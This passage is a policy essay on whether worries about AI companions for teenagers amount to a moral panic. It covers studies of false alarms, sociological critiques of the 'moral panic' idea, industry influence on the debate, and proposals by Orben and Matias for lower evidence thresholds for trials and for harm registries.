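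That result favors supporters of regulation more than it should. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if there was high confidence that the suspected hazard was safe, which is hard to establish for almost anything. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they also classed some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical link as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner's definition would also exclude the alarm over Dungeons and Dragons, because no government agency regulated the game.

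Mazur found that 13 of 31 warnings were false, while Hansen and Tickner confirmed only 4 of 88 supposed false alarms, even though Mazur's book was one of their main sources. The results differ mostly because the studies defined false alarms differently. Neither study covers alarms about media, and nobody seems to have made a complete list of those. The starting estimate for a new alarm about media should therefore be a wide range, and the one in five used above is only a guess within it.

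### Critics of the word "panic"

Some sociologists doubt that the concept of moral panic is sound, because disproportion is hard to measure. The criminologist P. J. Waddington argued that Stuart Hall and colleagues, in their work on muggings, had no criterion for telling a sober appraisal from a panic. Simon Watney went further, as Garland explains, arguing that sociologists only ever compare a reaction with their own picture of the facts.

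Garland answers that facts about harm can be checked, while moral judgments will always differ. This distinction is sensible, and it means the seven tests can help settle only the factual questions. For example, a trial could show whether an AI girlfriend makes a 15-year-old lonelier, but not whether a 15-year-old ought to have one.

Researchers' own values also affect which alarms they call panics. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on exaggerated fears, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet, but he came to believe that the problem was real and neglected. Jock Young, possibly the first to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, later criticized left-wing writers who had used the idea to play down crime as recorded crime rose.

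Tact also influences what researchers are willing to call a panic. Garland notes that after the September 11 attacks, leading experts on moral panics declined to apply the term to the reaction, though they admitted it fit in most respects. Bereaved parents lead much of the campaign over chatbots, so some researchers may be just as reluctant to point out weak evidence.

Garland also points out that sociologists have a term for overreaction (moral panic) and one for failing to react to something terrible (denial), but none for a reaction that fits the problem. Without one, the only choice seems to be between panic and denial. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues count ten separate disputes about the concept and regard them as productive.

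Outside universities, the main complaint about the label "moral panic" is that it helps industry. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to defend products linked to a possible hazard, and they describe complaints of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy of some industry groups. Technology companies help fund ITIF, the think tank that published Ambrose's warning about moral panic. But civil liberties groups use the term too, and companies' opponents also have interests. An argument's funding is a reason to check it carefully, but not to reject it. The tests help because they apply equally to claims of panic and claims of emergency.

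### The cost of waiting for proof

Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics, told the Associated Press that with social media "we had it all backwards". Companies released the product to everyone and looked for harm later. Choosing to wait for proof exposes children to harm if the alarm is warranted.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London. The inquest attributed her suicide partly to what she had seen online, while scientists were still debating whether such material does harm. Orben and Matias believe this scientific delay sustains itself, according to an account from the University of Cambridge. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to university scientists, who lack the money and data to produce strong causal evidence in time. Governments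 therefore struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Some executives have allegedly demanded causal evidence while declining to fund it.

In Orben's earlier cycle of technology panics, research came late mainly because scientists started again with each new technology. Here, companies are also partly responsible for the delay, and they benefit from it.

Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would set the standard, and it would drop further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would then study the harm and test remedies at the same time. Orben has been wary of making companies prove that a product is harmless, but this proposal is milder because it lowers the standard for experiments,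 not for permanent laws. It also fits the decision rule, since a short trial imposes little burden and can be worthwhile even when the harm is unlikely.

They also want public registries where people can report harm, like those for car crashes and polluted rivers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that people with urgent problems feel alienated when experts tell them to wait for more evidence. A registry would collect their accounts quickly and might reveal a new kind of failure.

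A registry could not show how common the failure is, however. Patricia Pulling's list of deaths, a sort of registry, misled people because it had no base rate. Orben and Matias address that problem better by proposing to add information about technology to existing records such as death registers. Those records include people who never used a chatbot, so researchers could compare them with people who did.

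The quickest useful experiment on AI companions would change one feature, such as memory, for a random half of teenage accounts and compare the two groups after a few months. Only the companies can do this at full scale. Meta did not publish its Facebook result, so before the trial began, a regulator would need to require the company to publish what it found.
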